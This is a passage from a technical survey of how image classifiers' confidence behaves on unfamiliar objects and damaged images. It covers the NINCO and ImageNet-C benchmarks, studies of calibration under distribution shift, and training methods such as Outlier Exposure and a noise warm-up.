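Half of Shin and Kim's test on similar objects is SSB-hard, where two in five images show a known class. This also explains part of the gap between similar and distant objects. But similarity still matters, because SSB-hard remained one of the two hardest sets after cleaning.

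### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set automatically, because filtering the images would require a detector that already solves the problem. They built theirs, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), by hand and checked all 5,879 photographs themselves. More than half of its 64 classes come from the Species dataset, and others come from collections of food, places and nursing-home equipment.

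The researchers excluded a class if it fitted any of the keywords for an ImageNet class, even loosely. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan, for instance, because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, although that class's scientific name covers only the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion. To help them remember ImageNet's thousand classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each photograph. They removed the photograph if an object from any of those thousand classes was even partly visible, or if they couldn't decide.

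The results vary widely between classes. The best combination in the study, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as belonging to a known class, mostly sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which the network tends to confuse with bagels and burritos. The fur seals can be recognised, since a similar network trained on the larger ImageNet, which has a class for them, identified 92% of them.

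Averaged over the 64 classes, plain confidence failed to reject 51.9% of the images with this vision transformer, and the Mahalanobis score 27.5%. With a ResNet-50, confidence did better, failing to reject 72.4% compared with 85.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Few scores beat confidence consistently across the networks. The most reliable was the relative Mahalanobis score, which also accounts for how unusual the image is for the training set as a whole.

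The averages depend on which 64 classes the researchers picked. As they point out, no one can draw a random sample from everything a classifier might encounter, so the 27.5% pass rate is not an estimate for any real camera.

### Merging two kinds of doubt

Researchers call a classifier's uncertainty aleatoric when an image is ambiguous between known classes, and epistemic when the image is unlike anything in the training set. The all-or-nothing threshold rule described earlier uses only epistemic uncertainty, and Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that it therefore rejects some unusual images that are easy to classify.

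Their alternative, Unified Uncertainty Calibration, turns epistemic doubt into one more logit. It needs a measure of unfamiliarity u, such as the Mahalanobis score, and a set of labelled, held-out ordinary images, but no unfamiliar ones. The 5% of held-out images with the highest u receive the new label "none of these". The method then fits a curve τ that converts u into a logit, choosing the curve with the lowest log loss on the relabelled set. The probability of "none of these" becomes

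p = exp(τ(u)) / (Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) + exp(τ(u)))

where the sum runs over the known classes. Suppose an image has logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse", and its unfamiliarity gives a fourth logit of 2. "None of these" gets a probability of 0.11 and "cat" gets 0.83. If the first three logits are 1, 1 and 0 instead, the same unfamiliarity gives "none of these" 0.53. An odd-looking cat keeps its label, and an equally odd image without a strong candidate is rejected.

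Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the merged version with the threshold rule on NINCO, where "none of these" is always the right answer. Each cell shows the threshold rule's result first and the merged version's second.

| Measure of unfamiliarity | Error on NINCO | ECE on NINCO | Error on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low maximum logit | 77.2% → 75.0% | 40.3% → 37.0% | 25.2% → 25.4% |
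| Distance to nearest neighbours | 73.3% → 68.2% | 35.1% → 31.0% | 27.4% → 27.1% |
| Mahalanobis score | 30.8% → 30.4% | 18.6% → 17.1% | 34.1% → 33.6% |

Merging always helped on NINCO, but by no more than about 5 points. The choice of measure mattered far more. The Mahalanobis score appears to be by far the best of the three, though part of its success may come from rejecting more images of every kind. Its error under the threshold rule rose from 24.9% on the ordinary photographs used to set the threshold to 34.1% on new ones, while the errors of the other two measures rose by less than a point.

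Even after merging, the ECE on NINCO was between 17% and 37%. This could be expected because the method learns about "none of these" from ordinary photographs that look unusual, which make up 5% of the held-out set by design. In use, the true probability that an unusual image shows an unknown object depends on how common unknown objects are, which can't be estimated from ordinary images.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

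Detection has improved a great deal on the older test sets. In 2022, Srivastava, Jain and Thigle tested four approaches, including plain confidence and temperature scaling with small pixel changes, in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*. Their best AUROC was 82.2%, with a 152-layer ResNet and settings tuned on the unfamiliar images. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues reached 95.8% on ImageNet-O with EVA02-L and the normalised Mahalanobis score. Most of the gain seems to come from the network, since the best of the 21 scores they tested reached only 79.5% with a ResNet-50, the design that ImageNet-O's images were selected to fool.

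The comparison favours EVA02-L, which was trained on the larger ImageNet before being fine-tuned on the usual thousand classes. ImageNet-O comes from that larger collection, so its objects are not new to the network even though they are outside the final class list. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an effect on NINCO and found no clear sign that pretrained networks did especially well on the classes they had already seen.

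Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a much harder test, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Another team had relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined these using reverse image searches and descriptions by a language model, and kept 655 showing objects that they could name and that were not on the class list. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". People had once accepted every one of these photographs as a known class, so they are far from typical of objects outside the list. ImageNet's training photographs presumably contain similar mistakes, so the networks may have learned some of the wrong answers.

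| Network | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, best score | Pass rate, confidence | Pass rate, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.8% | 74.2% | 85.8% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.7% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 69.2% |
| EVA02-L | 74.4% | 84.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 75.3% | 81.0% | 80.2% | 64.4% |

Plain confidence was not the best score for any of the eight networks in the study, by either measure. A score from the Mahalanobis family had the highest AUROC for six of them. The best scores for the other two use a softmax, one in a variant of entropy and the other applied to similarities between the image and the class averages. The AUROC of plain confidence varied little between networks, from 71.7% to 75.7%, although the largest network has more than 200 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50. On these images, better networks produce features that are more useful for detecting unfamiliar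 objects, but their confidence is only slightly more useful than that of weaker networks.

Low confidence is therefore still a useful warning, but high confidence is poor evidence that the object is on the class list. A system that has to notice unfamiliar objects needs a separate score, tested on the network that system uses. Such a score can't replace confidence, because a distance of 30, for example, doesn't measure how likely the label "bagel" is to be right.

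Some recent methods still use the logits. LogitGap, by Liang, Hou and colleagues, subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest one. This difference is the average lead from the previous section, so it ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does at a very high temperature. The new step is to keep only about the top fifth of the classes, because the logits of the least likely ones are mostly noise. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, this raised the AUROC from 73.6% to 76.5% on NINCO and from 79.5% to 81.5% on ImageNet-O.

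The lowest pass rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, about 51%, also came from a softmax, but over a longer class list. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class and added those names to the list that SigLIP2, another image-and-text model, compares with each photograph. The score is the share of the total probability that falls on the original thousand classes, so it drops when a photograph of a doughnut matches "doughnut" rather than "bagel". Adding the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar classes instead lowered the pass rate to 6%. This isn't possible in practice, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar objects will appear, but it shows that the model can tell most of these objects apart when given their names.

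## Tests on labelled images with added noise and other damage

Damaged images keep their correct labels, so researchers can use them to test whether a classifier's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy as the damage increases. Most tests of this kind use ImageNet-C or its small-image counterparts, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

### How the benchmarks damage a photograph

The 15 types of damage that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose for ImageNet-C fall into four groups.

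| Group | Types of damage |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of damage has five levels, which makes 75 damaged copies of the validation set. The damage varies from picture to picture where possible, so no two photographs get the same fog. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage.

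Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 types, since that would exaggerate how well a network copes with damage in general. They supply four more for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Many researchers have since tested on some or all of these four too, and the stable_datasets documentation page *cifar10 c* lists all 19 types for CIFAR-10-C. Papers' averages "on ImageNet-C" can therefore cover 15, 16 or 19 types.

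To add Gaussian noise, the program scales every colour value x to between 0 and 1, adds a separate random number, and clips the result:

x̃ = clip(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, c²)

The standard deviation c sets the noise level. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles. It draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean cx and replaces the pixel value x with that count divided by c. The result has standard deviation √(x/c), so bright areas get more noise than dark ones and black stays black. For shot noise, a smaller c means stronger noise. Impulse noise sets a random share of the values to 0 or 1.

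*ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on noise-resistant networks, gives these formulas with the settings for ImageNet-C. The CIFAR settings below come from an adapted copy of the benchmark's code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library.

| Level | Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C | Gaussian noise, CIFAR-C | Shot noise on mid-grey, ImageNet-C | Values replaced by impulse noise, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 3% |
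| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 27% |

(The first three columns of settings are standard deviations.)

The amount of damage at a given level differs between datasets. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-C falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, and the last three CIFAR-C levels are nearly the same. CIFAR-C probably uses weaker noise because a small picture has less room for noise to average out. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a block of 10 × 10 pixels covers 0.2% of the area, and averaging over it reduces noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 to about 0.04, so an object made of many such blocks is still visible. In a CIFAR photograph, the same block covers a tenth of the picture.

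Even at level 5 of ImageNet-C, the noise makes only about 19% of the values in a mid-grey area fully dark or fully bright. *ConwayNet* increases the noise to a standard deviation of 1.20, which raises that share to 68%. This is slightly more than in the pure static that Liang and colleagues used, but every image keeps its original label.

### What a label allows a tester to measure

Each photograph appears undamaged and at five levels of damage, with the same object and label. A change in calibration between levels must therefore come from the damage, not from a different mixture of objects. Photographs from a new camera or country don't allow this control.

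Strong damage can hide the object altogether, so *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out level 5. This is less of a problem for a calibration test. A thousand-class classifier that guesses at random on unrecognisable photographs will be right about 0.1% of the time, which is also the lowest confidence it can give. It can therefore be calibrated on such photographs if they have kept their labels, but not on pure static, where every answer is wrong.

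Averages across the types of damage are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness in terms of how often each type occurs in the real world, but nobody knows those frequencies, and the benchmark weights every type equally. As with NINCO, an average therefore doesn't estimate results for any real camera. It is also a poor measure of results on noise alone, since only three of the 15 types are noise.

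For each type of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a network's error rates at the five levels and divided the sum by the same total for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The scores varied by type. A ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightened photographs but 80% as many on photographs with Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not measure confidence on the damaged images, but others did within a year.

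### The comparison of 2019

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of producing confidence scores on increasingly damaged images. The baseline was an ordinary network with no adjustment. Three others were temperature scaling fitted on undamaged images, Monte Carlo dropout, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The fifth was stochastic variational inference (SVI), a way of training a Bayesian neural network. The remaining two applied dropout or SVI to the last layer only.

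The tests used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Each dataset had 80 damaged test sets, one for each of 16 types of damage at each of five levels. The table gives quartiles of the ECE over those 80 sets. A quarter of the sets had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper | ImageNet, lower | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper |
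|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
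| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the damage increased. Temperature scaling was still better than no adjustment, but it helped least where calibration was worst. On ImageNet, it reduced the lower quartile of calibration error by 46% and the upper quartile by only 21%. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on undamaged images does not guarantee good calibration on damaged ones.

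The ensemble did best on heavily damaged images. Its upper quartile on ImageNet, 0.053, was below the ordinary network's lower quartile. This is probably because separately trained networks make different mistakes on damaged images, so averaging their predictions lowers the confidence when they disagree. Suppose five networks each give 0.9 to their chosen class and 0.05 to each of two others. The average for "cat" is 0.9 if all five choose it, but 0.56 if three choose it and two choose "dog".

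An ensemble has more parameters than a single network, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. At medium and high levels of damage, the larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated. Ensembles of up to 50 networks helped further, but five networks gave most of the gain and took five times as much computation as one.

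The ensemble's advantage was smaller on mildly damaged images. On CIFAR-10, dropout and temperature scaling both had a smaller lower quartile than the ensemble. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's test showed that the ensemble's benefit doesn't necessarily extend to unfamiliar objects.

Dropout's results show why the ECE should be read alongside a second score. On ImageNet, dropout had a lower median ECE than the ordinary network (0.043 against 0.102), so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. But its median Brier score was higher (0.754 against 0.733), which means its probabilities were slightly worse overall. The ensemble improved both scores, with a median Brier score of 0.667.

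On ImageNet, last-layer dropout had a lower ECE than the ordinary network at all three quartiles, although Ovadia and colleagues write that both last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary network on shifted images. Their summary is roughly true for CIFAR-10.

SVI performed best in a preliminary experiment on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, although it was the least accurate method on undamaged ones. This advantage did not carry over to photographs. SVI was only middling on CIFAR-10, and the researchers found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

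### Larger networks and networks without convolutions

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 180 models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were accurate and well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their calibration worsened more slowly on ImageNet-C than that of the other families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on undamaged photographs but better calibrated on heavily damaged ones.

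Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of adjusting or averaging a given network, and found that a method's calibration on ordinary images poorly predicted its calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues compared different architectures, and found that those best calibrated on ordinary images were also best calibrated on shifted ones. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of comparison. However, the second finding did not hold for some later networks.

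### Six networks and 97 shifted test sets

Hekler and colleagues compared three established networks with three that they call current-generation. (All three of the newer designs were published by 2023, so they are no longer new.)

| Network | Group | Design | Training before the usual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Established | Convolutional | None |
| Swin | Established | Transformer | None |
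| Vision Transformer | Established | Transformer | Larger ImageNet |
| ConvNeXt | Newer | Convolutional | Larger ImageNet |
| BEiT | Newer | Transformer | Larger ImageNet, filling in hidden patches |
| EVA | Newer | Transformer | Larger ImageNet, filling in hidden patches |

They tested these on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, made up of 95 damaged versions (19 types of damage at five levels each) and two collections of real photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. They fitted the recalibration methods on a tenth of the undamaged validation photographs and excluded all damaged copies of those photographs from the tests.

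On undamaged images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. These newer networks were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues' 2017 networks were overconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in nearly every group of answers, its average confidence must have been about 77%.

This kind of error was easy to correct on undamaged images. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Isotonic regression and splines, which fit a curve instead of a single number, did better. Temperature scaling barely helped Swin, and Hekler and colleagues could not identify why.

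The expected calibration error (ECE) of the established networks rose with each increase in damage, as in earlier studies, but the ECE of the newer networks fell, even though their accuracy also fell.

The newer and established networks differed in the same way on the two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs that another team collected later by following the original ImageNet procedure. Compared with the original validation photographs, ECE on these was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the established ones.

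ImageNet-A is much harder. Its 7,500 photographs show known classes, but its makers selected them because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. The established networks' calibration became far worse, while the newer networks' ECE stayed about the same and ConvNeXt's improved slightly. As with ImageNet-O, the way the photographs were selected makes the comparison unfair to the ResNet-50.

### How damage can cancel underconfidence

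Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to a shift towards overconfidence in all six networks, which happens because damage to the images lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. A network that starts out underconfident therefore becomes better calibrated at first, while one that starts out overconfident becomes worse calibrated.

In an invented example, two classifiers always give the same answers, so they are equally accurate. One is calibrated on undamaged images, and the other always reports confidence 0.09 lower. For simplicity, suppose the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in every group of answers, so the ECE is the size of that gap.

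| Damage | Accuracy | Confidence, calibrated at first | ECE | Confidence, underconfident at first | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Level 1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Level 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Level 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The second classifier's ECE falls from 0.09 to zero as its accuracy drops from 86% to 72%. At level 5, where half its answers are wrong, its ECE is still lower than on undamaged photographs. But it responds to damage no better than the first classifier. The gap between confidence and accuracy shifts by 0.17 from undamaged images to level 5 for both classifiers, and only the starting value differs.

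Recalibration can also do harm in this example. Fitting the second classifier's confidence to undamaged images turns it into the first classifier. This reduces the ECE from 0.06 to 0.03 at level 1, but raises it from zero to 0.09 at level 3. In general, if a classifier begins underconfident by u and damage causes a drift of d, the ECE is |d − u| without recalibration and d with it. Recalibration therefore raises the ECE once the drift exceeds u/2, which is 0.045 here.

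At levels 1 and 2, recalibration considerably improved the newer networks' calibration. But at levels 4 and 5, all four recalibration methods gave EVA a higher ECE than it had without recalibration. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. Recalibration also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is moderate.

ConvNeXt started out more underconfident and stayed underconfident even under severe shift. Recalibration improved its calibration on ImageNet-V2 but raised its ECE on ImageNet-A. For the ResNet and the Vision Transformer, recalibration improved calibration on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

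The more flexible methods also lost their advantage as the damage increased. At level 5, temperature scaling calibrated the Vision Transformer better than isotonic regression or splines did, although both had worked better than temperature scaling on undamaged photographs.

### Whether a falling ECE is robustness

Minderer and colleagues had already seen ECE fall as damage increased in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, but did not accept this as robustness. In their view, an underconfident network is biased towards one level of damage and is worse calibrated on milder images as a result. After temperature scaling on undamaged photographs, this family's ECE rose with damage, as it did in all the others.

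They suspected label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels and so discourages high confidence. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in their main comparison that used it. To test this, they trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. Without recalibration, some smoothing always gave the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on the level of damage. With recalibration, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level, so smoothing had lowered the network's confidence without making that confidence respond better to damage.

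This is a strong argument against treating a falling ECE as proof of robustness. A classifier whose ECE happens to be zero at damage level 3 is useful only if the images are at that level, which its user generally doesn't know. A better measure is how much the gap between confidence and accuracy changes as the damage increases, and the two invented classifiers are equal by that measure.

The newer networks in Hekler and colleagues' study may still be more robust in this stricter sense. Their gap moved only slightly towards overconfidence, while the established networks' gap moved much more. After recalibration, which should have removed most of the newer networks' original underconfidence, they also had a lower ECE than the established networks on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. So cancellation seems to explain why the newer networks' ECE falls, but not all of their advantage.

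Some underconfidence can also be useful in practice. If a hospital sends low-confidence scans to a doctor, an underconfident classifier wastes some of the doctor's time, but an overconfident one lets mistakes through. Someone who expects mostly poor pictures might reasonably leave EVA unadjusted. To decide, they would need to judge which errors do more harm and estimate how poor the pictures will be.

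### The pattern vanished on skin images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on four sets of medical images: 780 breast ultrasound scans, about 5,600 chest X-rays of children, about 10,000 magnified skin photographs, and about 109,000 retinal scans. They used the ResNet, the Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT. For each medical task, they replaced the last layer, trained only that layer, and then trained the whole network with smaller changes to the early layers.

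The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four sets, although ConvNeXt had been much worse calibrated than the Vision Transformer on ImageNet. Recalibration worked about as well on skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three sets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods, whereas isotonic regression and splines had been best on ImageNet.

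The damage test covered only the skin photographs. It used 15 types of damage at five levels, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners and written characters on the image. This time the ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated the least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE.

The falling ECE can't be a property of the architecture alone, because ConvNeXt and BEiT no longer showed it when fine-tuned, even though their designs were unchanged. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to training, particularly to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. This is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations, because the fine-tuned networks also started from pretrained weights, and the images, the number of classes and the final stage of training all changed at once.

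Among the six networks, the Vision Transformer was pretrained on the larger ImageNet and still behaved like the established group, which suggests that this pretraining alone isn't enough to cause the difference. ConvNeXt didn't learn by filling in hidden patches, so that method doesn't seem necessary either. Given Minderer and colleagues' experiment, label smoothing or another technique that holds confidence down during training is an obvious candidate. But Hekler and colleagues did not test any of these possible causes separately, and they acknowledge that doing so would require many controlled training runs.

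They recommend ConvNeXt for applications that need reliable confidence estimates, with temperature scaling to correct its underconfidence on ordinary images. But in their own tests on ImageNet-A, temperature scaling made ConvNeXt's calibration worse, so the recommendation is safest when the shift is expected to be mild.

### Results from 2026, and CLIP

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* reports that a network is often best calibrated early in training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest at about the 60th of 200 passes through the training set. Its method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the early network and adds a penalty when the final network's probabilities move too far from the early network's. A second penalty uses the early network's features to discourage the final network from being certain about either of two classes when an image's features lie between the two classes' averages.

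On undamaged CIFAR-100 images, the method reduced the ECE from 9.19% to 1.28% and slightly raised accuracy, from 76.75% to 77.66%. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, its ECE was lower than that of most competing methods at every level of damage. Underconfidence on undamaged images can't explain much of this lower ECE. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so a network with an ECE of 1.28% has very little underconfidence for damage to cancel. The main limitation is that this part of the evaluation used one design on small images, where even the strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 0.10.

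In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested models including two versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, neither trained on ImageNet's labels. They found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on undamaged photographs. After temperature scaling on such photographs, damaging the images raised the calibration error of every model they tested.

In 2026, *SwordBench* measured CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C. Accuracy fell visibly from severity level 3 with Gaussian noise and from level 4 with shot noise, and the largest drops were at level 5. A calibrated CLIP would become less confident as its accuracy fell, but these figures don't include confidence, so they can't show whether CLIP does.

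## Training on noise or outliers to lower misplaced confidence

Fitting a temperature on clean photographs doesn't reliably fix a network's confidence on unfamiliar ones, so researchers have also tried changing how the network trains. In the best-controlled studies, they train two networks that differ in one respect and run the same confidence tests on both. One network may train with softer labels on ordinary photographs, or with extra images of noise or unrelated objects for which it learns to give low confidence. A network trained on static will do well on a test made of static, so the informative results come from images unlike the extra training images.

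### Softer targets

Ordinary training always rewards more confidence in a correct answer, because the target for the true class is a probability of 1. Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016, spreads a small share ε of the target evenly over all K classes:

ỹₖ = (1 − ε)yₖ + ε/K

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class. The loss, −Σₖ ỹₖ log pₖ, is lowest when the network outputs exactly those probabilities, which happens when the "cat" logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. A larger gap raises the loss. If the gap grows to 10, the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.90, whereas with ordinary labels it would fall almost to zero.

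The entropy penalty, from Pereyra and colleagues in 2017, leaves the labels alone and rewards the network for spreading its probability:

loss = −log p_y − βH

Here p_y is the probability of the true class, H is the entropy defined earlier, and β sets the strength of the reward. With ten classes, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9996 if β = 0.1 and 0.85 if β = 0.3. A small β has little effect because the entropy can't exceed 2.30 with ten classes, so making a very confident network less confident can lower its loss only slightly.

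Both methods limit confidence on the training photographs without training the network on anything unfamiliar. They may make it less confident about everything, including its correct answers, which doesn't necessarily help it detect unknown objects. In Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's test, softened labels improved calibration on ordinary photographs but made unknown classes slightly harder to detect.

The smoothed loss can be split into two parts:

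(1 − ε) × (−log p_y) + ε × (−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ)

The second part is the loss for an image whose target is an even split among the classes. Label smoothing applies a small amount of this loss to every photograph. The methods below apply this loss, or a similar one, at full strength to images that have no correct class.

### Noise images and the worst images near them

Hein and colleagues, who proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% far from its training images, also proposed a way to lower confidence closer in. They generate noise images during training, some from uniform static and some by shuffling the pixels of training photographs. They then blur the noise, so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other as they do in real pictures, and stretch the contrast back to the full range. The loss is

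average over photographs of −log p_y + λ × average over noise images of log(maxₖ pₖ)

where λ sets the weight of the noise term. That term is lowest when every class gets 1/K.

Their stronger version starts from each noise image and looks for nearby images that raise the network's confidence, then applies the penalty to the one with the highest confidence it finds. The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the plain noise images but without the search gave those images close to 10% confidence, but it was still almost fully confident about images that the search found nearby. Including the search in training kept confidence low on those as well.

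These results don't show that the network will have low confidence on unfamiliar photographs. On house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from about 80% with ordinary training to below 30% with the stronger method. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the network's training images, it stayed at about 76%. One possible reason is that house-number pictures, which are mostly blurry shapes on plain backgrounds, are closer to smoothed noise.

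### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use photographs of unrelated things in place of noise. For CIFAR networks, these outliers came from the same huge collection of small web pictures that Meinke and Hein later used, with the CIFAR images taken out. The loss is

average over photographs of −log p_y + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

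One can train a network this way from the start, or take a finished network and train it a little further.

The test sets, which were not among the training outliers, included house numbers, textures, scenes and several kinds of synthetic noise. Averaged over these sets, the AUROC rose from about 89% to 98% for a CIFAR-10 network and from 73% to 88% for a CIFAR-100 network. So training on photographs also helped with noise, which the network had never trained on.

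Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report that when they made outliers by adding Gaussian noise to the training photographs, the network did not learn to recognise other kinds of unfamiliar image, at least for complex datasets. I suspect the noisy photographs were too easy to tell from the originals, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The network may already have seen subjects like those in the test images, although the images themselves were new. The web collection came from searches for about 75,000 English nouns, so the outliers probably included plenty of scenes and textures much like those in the tests. The method therefore works best when the outliers resemble the images the classifier will be used on, and such outliers are easier to collect for holiday photographs than for a rare scanner fault.

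Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich also measured calibration on mixtures of ordinary and unfamiliar images, counting every answer on the unfamiliar ones as wrong. Outlier Exposure lowered the calibration error there too. This error depends on the proportions of the mixture, and it doesn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence on foggy photographs are right 80% of the time.

### A noise warm-up before any real data

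Cheon and Paik use noise only at the beginning, before training the network on any photographs. The idea comes from biology, since the brain's sensory areas are spontaneously active before birth. Their preprint appeared in 2024 and the journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 9 April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, a press release from their university, KAIST.

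The procedure is short:

1. Set the network's weights at random in the standard way.
2. Generate images of static the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, drawing each of the 3,072 values from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Give every image one of the ten labels at random, with no connection between image and label.
4. Train on these pairs as if they were real data, with fresh images and fresh labels at every step.
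5. Stop, and train on real photographs in the ordinary way.

The labels in step 4 are random, so the network can't learn to predict them and accuracy stays at 10%. The loss still falls, because the network learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes. If it gives each class a probability of 0.1, its average loss is log 10, or 2.30. If it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, it is still right a tenth of the time, but its average loss is 4.15. Averaged over the random labels, the loss for an image is −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ, the same term that Outlier Exposure applies to outliers. The warm-up applies this loss to Gaussian noise, and only before real training begins.

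Cheon and Paik began by finding that untrained ten-class networks gave confidence well above the 10% chance level on random noise and favored some classes over others. Random weights produce unequal logits, and softmax exaggerates the differences. For example, logits of 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −2 give a confidence of 0.42. They also mapped the confidence of a tiny network with two inputs and two classes. Before the warm-up, patches of high and low confidence were scattered over the plane, and afterward the map was nearly even.

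The low confidence carried over to real pictures. During the warm-up, Cheon and Paik also showed the network CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers without training on them, and its confidence on both approached 10%. Since its accuracy was also about 10%, its ECE dropped. But a program that answered "cat" with 10% confidence every time would be calibrated in the same way, so it is more useful to test whether the calibration lasts after the network has learned to classify.

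The main test compared ten networks trained with the warm-up and ten trained without it, all using 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. (The captions give 4,000, but the methods section mentions 1,000 for the "primary analysis".) The networks had six layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer and no convolutions. The networks without the warm-up were overconfident. In the warmed-up networks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from zero (P = 0.432), but a test with only ten networks could easily miss a modest gap.

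The warmed-up networks also had a lower ECE, with P below 0.001. With ten networks on each side, a P value that low means that the warmed-up network had the lower ECE in roughly nine or more of every ten possible pairings. This is good evidence that the effect is real in this setting, but the P value doesn't measure how large the effect is, and the preprint gives the ECE values only in graphs.

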